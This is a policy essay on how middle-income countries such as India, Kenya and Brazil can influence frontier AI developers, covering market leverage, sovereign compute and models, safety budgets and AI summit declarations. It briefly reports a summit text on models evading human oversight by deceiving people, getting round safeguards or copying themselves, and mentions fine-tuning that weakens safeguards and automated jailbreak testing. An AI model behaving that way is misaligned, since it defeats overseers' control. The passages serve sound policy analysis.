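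The two arguments apply to different kinds of rule. A developer can write a report for one country and not its neighbours, and it can switch filters and features on or off by country. But if a regulator requires it to train a model to refuse to help with weapons, releasing one version everywhere is probably cheaper. A test before release leaves the model unchanged but reveals something about every copy of it, so Kenya would benefit from a test that the EU required if somebody passed on the results.

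In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia used access to their markets to press a developer over its product's filters and features. They blocked Grok, the chatbot of the American developer xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of women and children. Within days xAI stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and blocked some other images only in countries where they were illegal. Both governments had lifted their blocks by early February. British, European, Californian and Indian authorities were also pressing xAI at the time, so the changes were not due to Indonesia and Malaysia alone. The changes xAI announced restricted what Grok would produce, and the company did not say that it had retrained the underlying model.

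A company can also respond by withholding products from a market. In 2024 Meta declined to offer the EU new models that could process images, saying the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

Early evidence gives little support for a Brussels effect from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies around the world, while the AI Act has left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, mentions the Act. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and privacy policies are unlikely to show changes in safety testing.

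The EU's code of practice is a better test of this influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, but that a developer that doesn't sign it still has to show that it complies with the Act in another way. This suggests that access to the EU market is valuable enough that most leading American developers will accept safety commitments on paper. It is harder to establish whether they have changed any model because of the code.

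Few governments have followed the EU's AI Act so far. Apart from Peru's laws, CEPA found similar frameworks only in Canada and Brazil, where they were still being drafted. Schwab and colleagues found that countries borrowing from the Act tend to take its rules for high-risk uses, the part that affects frontier developers least. No country in their sample has adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name.

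Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the EU AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which regulators try different approaches and learn from one another, than a Brussels effect. Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) goes further, arguing that the effect has reversed. It cites European delays under pressure from industry and member states, and the EU's new enthusiasm for promoting AI.

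European rules may also affect companies in middle-income countries more than they affect American developers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which draws on evidence from four African countries, describes how an EU client can write information or monitoring duties into its contract with a supplier, even if the Act may not apply to that supplier. The supplier must then comply to keep the business, and a small Nairobi firm can't refuse the way OpenAI might be able to.

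### When is a market worth the trouble?

Leicht concedes that the conditions for selling in a vital market can shape development. Few middle-income markets are vital yet, and a rough calculation shows how far they are from it. Let R be a developer's yearly revenue in a market, m the share of that revenue it keeps as profit, and C the yearly cost of complying with a rule. It should comply if

m × R > C.

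OpenAI doesn't publish its Indian revenue. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that the app earned $3.6 million there in about three months of 2025, or roughly $15 million a year. That estimate excludes web and business sales, and OpenAI has since introduced an Indian plan at ₹399 a month, a little over $50 a year. If 5% of the weekly users paid for that plan, about the share of ChatGPT users who paid worldwide in 2025, Indian revenue would be about $250 million a year. If half of that were profit, OpenAI would have $125 million a year at stake.

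Nobody outside the companies has good figures for the cost of compliance. For illustration, an independent test and the paperwork might cost a developer $20 million a year, while a rule that forces it to change its model or delay a release might cost $200 million. At those assumed costs, India could get a developer to accept the test but not to change its model.

Middle-income countries would have more influence if they acted together. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico together produce about 2.8 times India's output. If spending on ChatGPT rises in line with output, $350 million of OpenAI's profit would be at stake, enough to justify the more expensive rule. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more general case for cooperation, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but together they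 can keep some control over their technology.

The nine countries would have to agree on a single test. If each wrote its own, at $20 million per test, OpenAI would pay $180 million. Accepting the results of tests that developers already run for the EU would be cheaper still. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, although evaluators say companies often give them days rather than weeks. Making one of these existing tests compulsory would add less to a developer's costs than creating a new one.

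The United States could upset this calculation. If OpenAI thinks there is a chance p that American pressure will make the countries withdraw their rule, holding out looks cheaper, and it should comply only if

(1 − p) × m × R > C.

With p at 50%, the nine countries have only $175 million of leverage.

| Where the rule applies | Profit at stake | Rule costing $20 million | Rule costing $200 million |
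|---|---:|---|---|
| India | $125 million | Comply | Leave |
| Nine countries | $350 million | Comply | Comply |
| Nine countries, 50% chance of withdrawal | $175 million | Comply | Hold out |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If Indian revenue were only the $15 million a year that the Appfigures estimate implies, even the cheap test wouldn't be worth paying for. The 95 million people who don't pay also cost money to serve. But OpenAI offered the new plan free for a year to Indians who signed up from November 2025, so it evidently expects the market to be worth much more later. A bigger fine wouldn't help much, because a developer can avoid it by leaving the market.

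The calculation hardly applies to companies that publish their models for anyone to download, as most leading Chinese developers do. These companies have less revenue to lose, and a government that banned their apps could not recall the copies of the models already in the country.

US retaliation would hurt the government far more than the developer. India sold about $87 billion of goods to the United States in the 2025 financial year, so an extra ten-point tariff on those goods would cost up to $8.7 billion a year in duties, shared between Indian exporters and American buyers. That is about 35 times OpenAI's assumed revenue in India. An Indian minister would therefore need a very strong reason to risk such a tariff over a safety test.

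The threat is realistic. In August 2025 Donald Trump said he would impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies. Two months earlier, Canada had dropped its digital services tax two days after he broke off trade talks over it. India abolished a 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025 while it was negotiating with Washington. These disputes were mostly about money, so they don't prove that the United States would punish a rule on AI safety, but they show that governments richer than Kenya's give way to American trade pressure.

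Governments can also back down under pressure at home. On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry told companies to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

Developers might not bother to seek the US government's help against a rule that costs little to follow. Middle-income countries therefore have a better chance of getting developers to report incidents or share existing test results than of getting them to change how they train models.

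### Other sources of influence

Middle-income countries can make some use of the EU's power over developers. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, run its own evaluations, and order a model off the European market. Iradukunda suggests that countries outside the EU keep databases of serious incidents, organised by the categories in the code of practice, and share them with the Office. A failure that Kenyan doctors reported could then lead to an investigation that Kenya has no power to open. However, the Office is short of staff and would probably put European concerns first. Washington could also pressure the EU instead of the countries themselves.

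Governments can set conditions on the AI systems they buy without any new power over developers. Leicht distinguishes between asking suppliers for evidence about a model and favouring domestic suppliers, which he thinks leads to protectionism. Schwab and colleagues found no rules favouring domestic suppliers in their sample. Japan's 2026 guideline is a useful example because it requires tests before a ministry starts using a system and again after a major update, but it binds only companies that sell to the government.

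**Talent.** Silicon Valley depends on Indian engineers. Indians received about 71% of the H-1B skilled-worker visas that the United States approved in its 2024 financial year, though only some of the recipients work on AI. India could use this as leverage only by stopping its citizens from working abroad, which would be unjust and very unpopular. The US government doesn't seem worried about losing them, since it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications in September 2025. Engineers have some influence of their own, as when more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but the countries where they were born don't control how they use it.

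Workers who label data have even less bargaining power. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. Its Kenyan workers lost that income, while Scale AI could find workers elsewhere.

China has shown that minerals can provide leverage. In 2025, the United States agreed to a trade truce after China restricted exports of rare earths. China's leverage comes more from its refineries, which other countries can't quickly replace, than from its mines. Brazil has the second-largest known reserves of rare earths but mines very little.

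Indonesia produces more than half of the world's mined nickel. In 2020 it banned exports of the ore to make companies refine it in Indonesia, and they built smelters there. But Chinese companies own most of those smelters, and nickel goes mainly into steel and batteries, so Indonesia's nickel gives it little influence over AI developers.

Countries in the chip supply chain are better placed to influence developers. Leicht accepts that they have leverage over AI development, although he thinks using it would be economic suicide. Malaysia is the clearest middle-income example. It has about 13% of the world market for packaging and testing chips, but electronics make up around 40% of its exports. If it held back deliveries to demand safer AI, it would damage its own economy at once, and its customers would start moving the work to other countries.

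Schwab and colleagues roughly measured these assets as part of the scores they used to check their sample. Taiwan and Japan score about 6.5 out of ten for minerals, chipmaking and computing infrastructure, followed by India at 5.2, Brazil at 3.3, South Africa at 1.8 and Kenya at 0.6. The score measures what a country has rather than whether it could safely withhold it, so it probably overstates each country's influence.

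**Data-centre sites.** Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced plans in late 2025 to invest a total of $67.5 billion in India over four or five years, although Amazon's $35 billion covers all its businesses. That is about $14 billion a year, or roughly 2% of what the five largest American investors were expected to spend on AI in 2026. If India imposed conditions they disliked, they could build most of the data-centre capacity elsewhere.

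A host government gains leverage once a company has built its data centre, because the buildings and power lines can't be moved. It could then threaten to cut the electricity or raise taxes, but that would deter future investors. It would do better to negotiate before it grants land, water and power. The American companies want fast approvals, and in return a state government could ask them to warn it promptly of any incident in which their AI agents enter local systems. Unlike a limit on training, this requirement would give them little reason to choose another site.

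## Do national compute and local-language models reduce dependence?

A government that can't influence a foreign developer can try to rely on it less. The test of sovereign AI is whether a state could keep using it if foreign suppliers withdrew. India's programme offers the best evidence because its budget is public and outsiders have tested some of the models it supports.

### Where India's money goes

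India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion at the 2026 exchange rate). The breakdown below comes from the Financial Express article *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
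| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The government has been slow to spend the Mission's funds. It spent only ₹19 crore in the first financial year. That amount plus the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore budgeted for the next two years is less than 18% of the total.

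Private companies such as Yotta and Tata Communications install most of the chips, and the Mission subsidises the hours that other organisations use. By June 2026 the companies had committed more than 45,000 chips. By March the Mission had approved 190 projects, of which 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). By July it had approved 237 projects and allocated them 9.3 million chip-hours. The government's online repository, AIKosh, then held more than 14,000 datasets and 331 models.

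The Mission also supports 20 proposals for Indian models, twelve large and eight small, and lets the applicants keep the intellectual property (ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has built Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that covers English and India's 22 officially recognised languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil model. In November the IT ministry presented three more models, the largest with 26 billion parameters.

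India has trouble getting people to use the chips it already has. Officials told Business Standard, in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), that demand was too low and that the government would probably encourage the successful bidders to sell computing time worldwide. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that nearly 80% of the Mission's chips sit unused, according to Financial Express. If all 45,000 chips ran day and night, they would supply 9.3 million hours of computing time in under nine days.

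Bureaucracy explains part of this. Founders have run into eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on some leases for fine-tuning, according to Outlook Respawn. Rhodium also points to weak demand. Few Indian start-ups train models, and the big IT firms prefer global cloud services because they have clients in many countries. In its latest bidding round, the government plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips and pass it on to users. This protects the suppliers, but taxpayers will pay for any time that goes unused.

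Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the Mission should spend less on compute, which gets cheaper every year without public money, and more on language data. The idle chips support his argument. Good recordings of Santali or Konkani would also stay useful long after today's chips are obsolete. But if India published the data, Google and OpenAI could train on it too. Indians would then get better AI in their own languages, but perhaps from the same foreign companies as before.

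### Brazil, Indonesia, Latin America and South Africa

Brazil's AI plan has a larger headline budget, R$23 billion (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, but more than half of that is credit that companies must repay. The largest share, nearly R$14 billion, goes to innovation in business, and R$5.8 billion goes to infrastructure and research, including a new supercomputer. A private company, Maritaca AI, makes the country's best-known language model, Sabiá. Its developers built the first version in 2023 by further training Meta's LLaMA on Portuguese text, and found that it roughly matched GPT-3.5 on a set of Portuguese tests.

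The Indonesian telecoms operator Indosat and technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024. They adapted small open-weight models from Meta and Google to Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and released a 70-billion-parameter version the next year. The early versions did better in those languages than the models they were based on, but the test wasn't independent, because AI Singapore ran it and had also helped build Sahabat-AI.

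Latam-GPT is a project led by Chile's national AI centre, with contributors from Brazil, Mexico and more than a dozen other countries. The team launched it in February 2026 after spending about $550,000. It trained the model on Amazon's cloud, starting from a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters.

The South African start-up Lelapa AI trained a tiny model, InkubaLM, from scratch. Released in 2024, it has 0.4 billion parameters and covers Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Its developers reported that it beat many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative. For harder tasks, speakers of African languages still depend heavily on foreign companies. On IrokoBench, a 2024 set of tests in African languages, the best open-weight model scored only 63% as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

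### How much computing power this is

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision developers normally use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic average is about 400 trillion, or 40% of the maximum. On that assumption, the hours the Mission has allocated would supply

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

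This estimate is probably too high for the 9.3 million hours. It treats every chip as an H100, but the Mission also offers slower chips, and Business Standard reports that H100s made up 12,896 of the 18,693 chips in the first round of bidding. Some projects will not use all their hours, and others will use theirs to run finished models.

All 237 projects together received about enough compute to train one model just past the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly 40 times India's total, to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025.

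The official figure may leave out a large part of India's compute. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government release, values the support for Sarvam at ₹247 crore. The blog veda.ng relays press reports that this paid for 4,096 H100s for six months, in a deal that might also give the government a 1–2% stake in the company. These figures are consistent, since 4,096 chips supply about 17.9 million hours in six months and ₹247 crore buys about 17.6 million hours at the Mission's H100 price of ₹140. But either number of hours is nearly twice the official total for all 237 projects. If that total excludes Sarvam's chips, India's real figure is closer to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

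We can estimate a model's training compute by counting about six operations per active parameter per token. Sarvam's larger model uses 10.3 billion parameters at a time, according to the company's model card, *Sarvam-105B*. The company trained it on 12 trillion tokens (Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*).

| Model, programme or threshold | Operations |
|---|---:|
| InkubaLM | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
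| Sarvam 30B | 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 9.3 million hours, all IndiaAI projects | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 4,096 H100s for six months | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Grok 4 took nearly 700 times as much compute as Sarvam 105B. The two Sarvam models together needed only about 4% of the compute that the company's reported chips could provide in six months. Sarvam would have used some of the rest for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training, and it may have run its chips less efficiently than this estimate assumes.

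India's installed chips could together do much more than this, but no developer can use them as a single machine because they vary in type and belong to more than a dozen companies. If all 45,000 were H100s in one machine, a three-month run would perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above California's threshold for a frontier model.

### How good the models are

Sarvam says its larger model matches or beats most models of its size and wins 90% of comparisons in Indian languages. The company wrote the Indian-language test itself. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to prepare reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 to judge the results, so it relied on American models to evaluate its own.

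*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is less favorable. The larger model scored 18 on the company's intelligence index and the smaller one 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 33, and the best closed models scored above 50 at the time. Sarvam 105B did relatively well on some agent tasks, but it solved only 1.5% of a set of hard programming tasks. Both models tended to give a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer.

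The index is in English, so it misses most of what Sarvam set out to do. Speech recognition is a fairer test. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), a paper presenting a rival Indian speech model, measured the percentage of words that each system got wrong:

| Language | Google's Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam's Saaras v3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Bengali | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Kannada | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Assamese | 23.2 | 19.1 |
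| Konkani | 80.9 | 57.3 |

Local developers seem to add most where foreign companies have the least commercial reason to try. Sarvam had no advantage in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and is worth Google's attention. Its lead was largest in Konkani, but that result comes from only eleven minutes of audio, and its system still got more than half the words wrong, too many for it to be much use.

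Foreign companies may still close the gap. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia reports that when it raised the share of Indian-language material in one stage of training from 10% to 30% in experiments, the average score on four tests rose from 63.1 to 65.6. It plans to release its training data and, with the Indian research group AI4Bharat, a set of human-checked tests. Indian developers could build on both, but so could their foreign competitors.

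Adapting a foreign model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Gnani, another company the Mission supports, built a model it calls sovereign from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Nvidia had designed the original model's tokens mainly for other languages, so words in eight Indian languages took an average of 3.5 tokens each. Gnani added 32,000 tokens and reduced the average to 2.2, which makes the model cheaper to run in those languages. It then trained the model further on English and Indian-language text.

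In the last stage of training, Gnani rewarded the model for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and science, but not for answering in the language of the question. On one kind of task in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 9% to 92%. Raj and colleagues corrected this problem in an experimental version, but the public version still has it. Overall, compared with the model it started from, the released model scored 5.2 points higher on Indian-language tests and 1.7 points lower in English. Larger open-weight models still beat it in both.

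### What would survive a withdrawal

If American suppliers cut India off completely, Sarvam's models would keep working, because the company has published their parameters and runs them on chips already in India. Gnani's would too, because Nvidia can't recall the copy of Nemotron it started from. Sahabat-AI and Latam-GPT would be equally safe from a cutoff if their operators had local machines to run them on. This is real independence for translation, voice services and answering citizens' questions, and it would last for several years.

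Companies that use foreign models over the internet would have problems the same day if they lost access. Rhodium found that most Indian businesses send their AI work abroad through global cloud services, and that India's own data centres serve little of it. Kumari reports that when foreign companies restricted some of their models in India, the investor Aakrit Vaish said this could push start-ups towards open-source models. Those models are often Chinese or American too, but a start-up can keep using a copy it has downloaded.

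Chips would be the next problem. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament in March that advanced chips are "primarily manufactured in one country". India has approved twelve semiconductor projects, but none will replace Nvidia's best products soon. The chips in Indian data centres would keep working until they failed or became too slow to be useful. The state's own planned system in Delhi would have about as much computing power as 1,100 H100s, but buying foreign-made chips for it would not reduce India's dependence on their maker.

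Foreign expertise is harder to measure. Sarvam says it developed and carried out every stage of training in-house. Nvidia says its engineers helped build the models and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia's software. These accounts could both be fair if Sarvam made the decisions and Nvidia made the system run efficiently. Two of the models that the IT ministry presented in November rely more heavily on a foreign company, because their developer, ZenteiQ, trained them on Google's chips in Google's cloud.

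India is also spreading its dependence among more partners. The Emirati group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras, in a deal signed in February and formalised in May. Joshi explains that the UAE will pay for it, the chips will be American, and Indian rules will govern the data. She calls this kind of arrangement "managed interdependence". It gives India control over who sees its data, and a partner with a stake in the project if there is a dispute. But Washington would still have a say over replacement chips, and Abu Dhabi would gain some influence.

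National models help least with the dangers that most worry governments. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do needs a model as strong as the one the criminals use, and a model that fails 98% of hard programming tasks isn't strong enough. That is why CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, sought access to Claude Mythos even though the Indian government had paid for its own models.

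### Would a club of countries do better?

*Capability club*, a paper from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that middle powers share the cost. The European Union would let countries such as India, Canada and Japan use its planned "gigafactories", which are to cost €20 billion and host up to 100,000 advanced chips. In return, these countries would contribute money and offer access to their own machines. The members would also research cheaper routes to advanced AI together, so that they might not have to match American spending.

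A club of countries that pooled 100,000 chips as fast as H100s could train a model with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations) in about five months. No middle-income country except China could do this alone. But the model would be comparable to the best of mid-2025, and the leaders would have better ones by the time it was ready. Catching up and keeping up would cost something closer to Leicht's figure of $500 billion over four years.

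A club of countries sharing compute would still depend on Nvidia for most of its chips. Its members would also have to agree on whose project ran first and who could use the results. India has idle chips to offer in exchange for access, but Kenya would have to pay or rely on other members' generosity, and work on Kenyan languages might come last.

Existing groups have made little progress. The BRICS leaders welcomed a network of start-up incubators in September, but their proposed innovation fund "remains conceptual", as Abrar (2026) reports in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*. Latam-GPT is a more useful example for poorer countries. Its members mainly pooled text and expertise, which are easier to share than chips because one country can use a dataset without taking it from another. Pooling these can give a language with a few million speakers a better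 model than its government could afford alone, though it won't produce a frontier model.

ECFR would leave safety rules for later, since most middle powers care more about innovation. But a club that wants to reach the frontier should set those rules first. Its members would have the most influence over a training run before they had paid for it, and could agree then on which tests the model must pass. Once the model nearly matched American ones, they would feel the same pressure as everyone else to release it quickly.

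### More builders or better overseers?

Today's national programmes are too small to add competition to the race, though some safety advocates worry that every new developer does. No leading American or Chinese developer will skip a safety test to stay ahead of a model trained with a seven-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model wouldn't change this much. If it used 30 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would take 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than 1% of Grok 4's total. Publishing such models also gives criminals little, because they can already download better ones.

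Fine-tuning deserves more attention because it can weaken a model's safeguards. Gnani's main training runs took about 53,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than $80,000 at the Mission's H100 price, excluding failed runs and experiments. Somebody could spend a similar sum on retraining a much stronger open-weight model to help with cyberattacks. Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. If a model can stop answering in Hindi because its training didn't reward answers in Hindi, it might stop refusing dangerous requests for the same reason. A developer who adapts a foreign model therefore has to test its safeguards again rather than rely on the original company's results.

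Others argue, with some justification, that a country needs people who can build models if it is to check other developers' models. Sarvam used automated attacks to find prompts that got past its model's safeguards, then trained the model to refuse them. Raj and colleagues tested Gnani's model on 5,965 safety examples in twelve Indian languages. It handled 86.5% correctly, but only about 70% of those on gender and caste discrimination. A team in London would struggle to write many of those examples, let alone mark the answers.

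But these tests mostly measure whether a model refuses or avoids harmful content, not its dangerous capabilities. And the people with the skills work for companies that want to sell models, so the state would have to hire or borrow them. If oversight were the only goal, adapting an open-weight model and testing it thoroughly would train a team for a tiny fraction of what the IndiaAI Mission costs. National programmes need to justify most of their spending by what they do for languages, public services and industry.

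### How much goes to safety

India has budgeted ₹20.46 crore over five years for safe and trusted AI, or about $430,000 a year. The Mission plans to spend 223 times as much on compute. Sarvam alone has received twelve times as much support as the entire safety budget. A basic safety institute in another country costs several million dollars a year. According to Kumari, India's safety money has to cover privacy, bias and explainability as well as risk assessment. Research on catastrophic risk can therefore get only part of it, and perhaps none.

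This budget line doesn't include everything India spends on safety. Sarvam paid for its safety training out of a different part of the budget, and CERT-In has its own funds. Even if the true figure were five times higher, it would still be only 1% of the Mission's budget.

Brazil's plan sets aside R$103 million, about 0.45% of its total, for regulation and governance. This money covers more than safety research and includes a planned centre on algorithmic transparency. Latam-GPT's entire budget would not pay for a basic safety institute for a year.

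India could do much more safety testing without a large new budget, because it has idle chips. If the Mission reserved 1% of its 45,000 chips for this work, evaluators would have 450, enough to run several of the largest open-weight models at once. At ₹140 per chip-hour, that time would be worth about ₹55 crore a year, 13 times the average yearly safety budget, but using idle chips would cost far less.

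The subsidies also give the government some leverage over domestic developers. It could require Sarvam to submit a model for testing as a condition of funding for the next one, but it can't require OpenAI to submit its models.

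## What summits and the UN process have changed

India can't require OpenAI to submit a model for testing, but it can try to persuade the governments that could. Since 2023, the main places to do this have been international AI summits and, more recently, two UN bodies. As the summits grew, their language on catastrophic risk weakened. Some people who worry about that risk blame the larger number of participants. Others reply that a few rich countries had no right to set the terms for everyone, and that a broader process is more legitimate even if its texts are vague.

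### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Its participants, 28 countries and the European Union, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not (UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that don't follow human intent. They resolved to study these risks together, build their own policies and meet again. They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but didn't oblige any company or government to do anything specific. They also welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity.

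At Seoul in May 2024, leaders and ministers signed separate texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The leaders of ten rich countries and the EU supported AI safety institutes and cooperation between them, but did not describe any severe risk. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model might help people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

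The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' text is more specific about loss of control than any other summit text.

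The February 2025 Paris statement, reproduced by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contained no thresholds and did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement dealt instead with a platform for public-interest AI, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, and it reaffirmed the signatories' commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the UN.

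The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 doesn't contain the word "safety" at all.

| Text | Extreme risks named | Countries | Middle-income signatories include | US | China |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, issues of control | 28 | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | None | 10 | None | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Weapons, evasion of human oversight | 27 | India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria | Yes | No |
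| Paris, 2025 | None | 58 | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 87 | India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico | Yes | Yes |

The EU signed all five. Malaysia and Vietnam are not on any of the lists, and the New Delhi figures come from an early list that later grew.

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, measured the decline by counting references to AI safety. They found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. They counted only the leaders' text for Seoul, which is why they list India as absent. Most importantly, the count doesn't show that the leaders at Seoul used the word "safety" often but said little about danger.

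India, Indonesia and Kenya signed both the strongest text and the weakest, so it is hard to argue that their presence kept severe risks out of the weakest one. Their signatures in Seoul are only modest evidence of commitment, because the ministers there promised to promote outside evaluation of dangerous frontier models developed in their own jurisdictions, and these three countries had no such models.

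### What New Delhi produced

India was the first middle-income country to host the summit, and it wanted to discuss using AI more than restraining it. The declaration's seven themes include skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. The full text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses "voluntary" ten times. In most cases the signatories "take note" of a project without promising to join or fund it.

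The declaration comes closest to addressing frontier risk in "Secure and Trusted AI", one of its seven themes. There, the signatories recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They say that understanding "the potential security aspects" remains important, but do not specify them. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could be useful to a small testing institute in Kenya or Malaysia if someone adds tests for dangerous capabilities.

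The New Delhi Declaration came out a day late, on a Saturday evening, with the United States and China among its supporters, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Russia also signed, as did Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement. Counts of the endorsements differ, probably because countries kept joining after publication. Fortune counted 88 countries and international organisations, the embassy's list has 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries plus two organisations in one essay, and "over ninety-two" countries and organisations together in another.

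Singh and colleagues argue that this support shows a Global South country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. But the commitments on India's own priorities were also weak. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, is non-binding, and only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it. If poorer countries had given up safety language in exchange for development commitments, they would probably have got more than this.

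The companies made their own promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam and Gnani. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), they made two voluntary pledges:

- **Usage data.** By the next summit, the companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems. Governments could use these to study the effects of AI on jobs, skills and productivity.
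- **Multilingual testing.** The companies will improve how they evaluate their models in different languages, cultures and local settings.

The companies are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which the OECD helps to run, but nobody can penalise them for doing little.

The usage data will probably not shed light on catastrophic risk, since the companies did not promise to report misuse or incidents. The testing pledge has more potential. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it clear, though nonbinding, and credit years of research and advocacy for its adoption. Safeguards have failed more often in languages such as Zulu than in English, so a developer could close a gap by testing whether its model refuses harmful requests in many languages.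 But a developer could also keep its promise by testing only how accurately its model answers questions in Hindi.

The companies had promised much more in Seoul, where sixteen of them agreed to set their own thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. That promise was also voluntary, but an outsider could compare what a company had written with what it did. The New Delhi pledges offer no similar check on dangerous models.

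It is too early to say whether the companies have kept the New Delhi pledges, because the usage findings aren't due until the Geneva summit in 2027. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with the organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI during the New Delhi summit. Abhishek Singh, who leads the IndiaAI Mission, hoped that the new Global South network of research organisations would help companies comply.

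### Why "safety" disappeared

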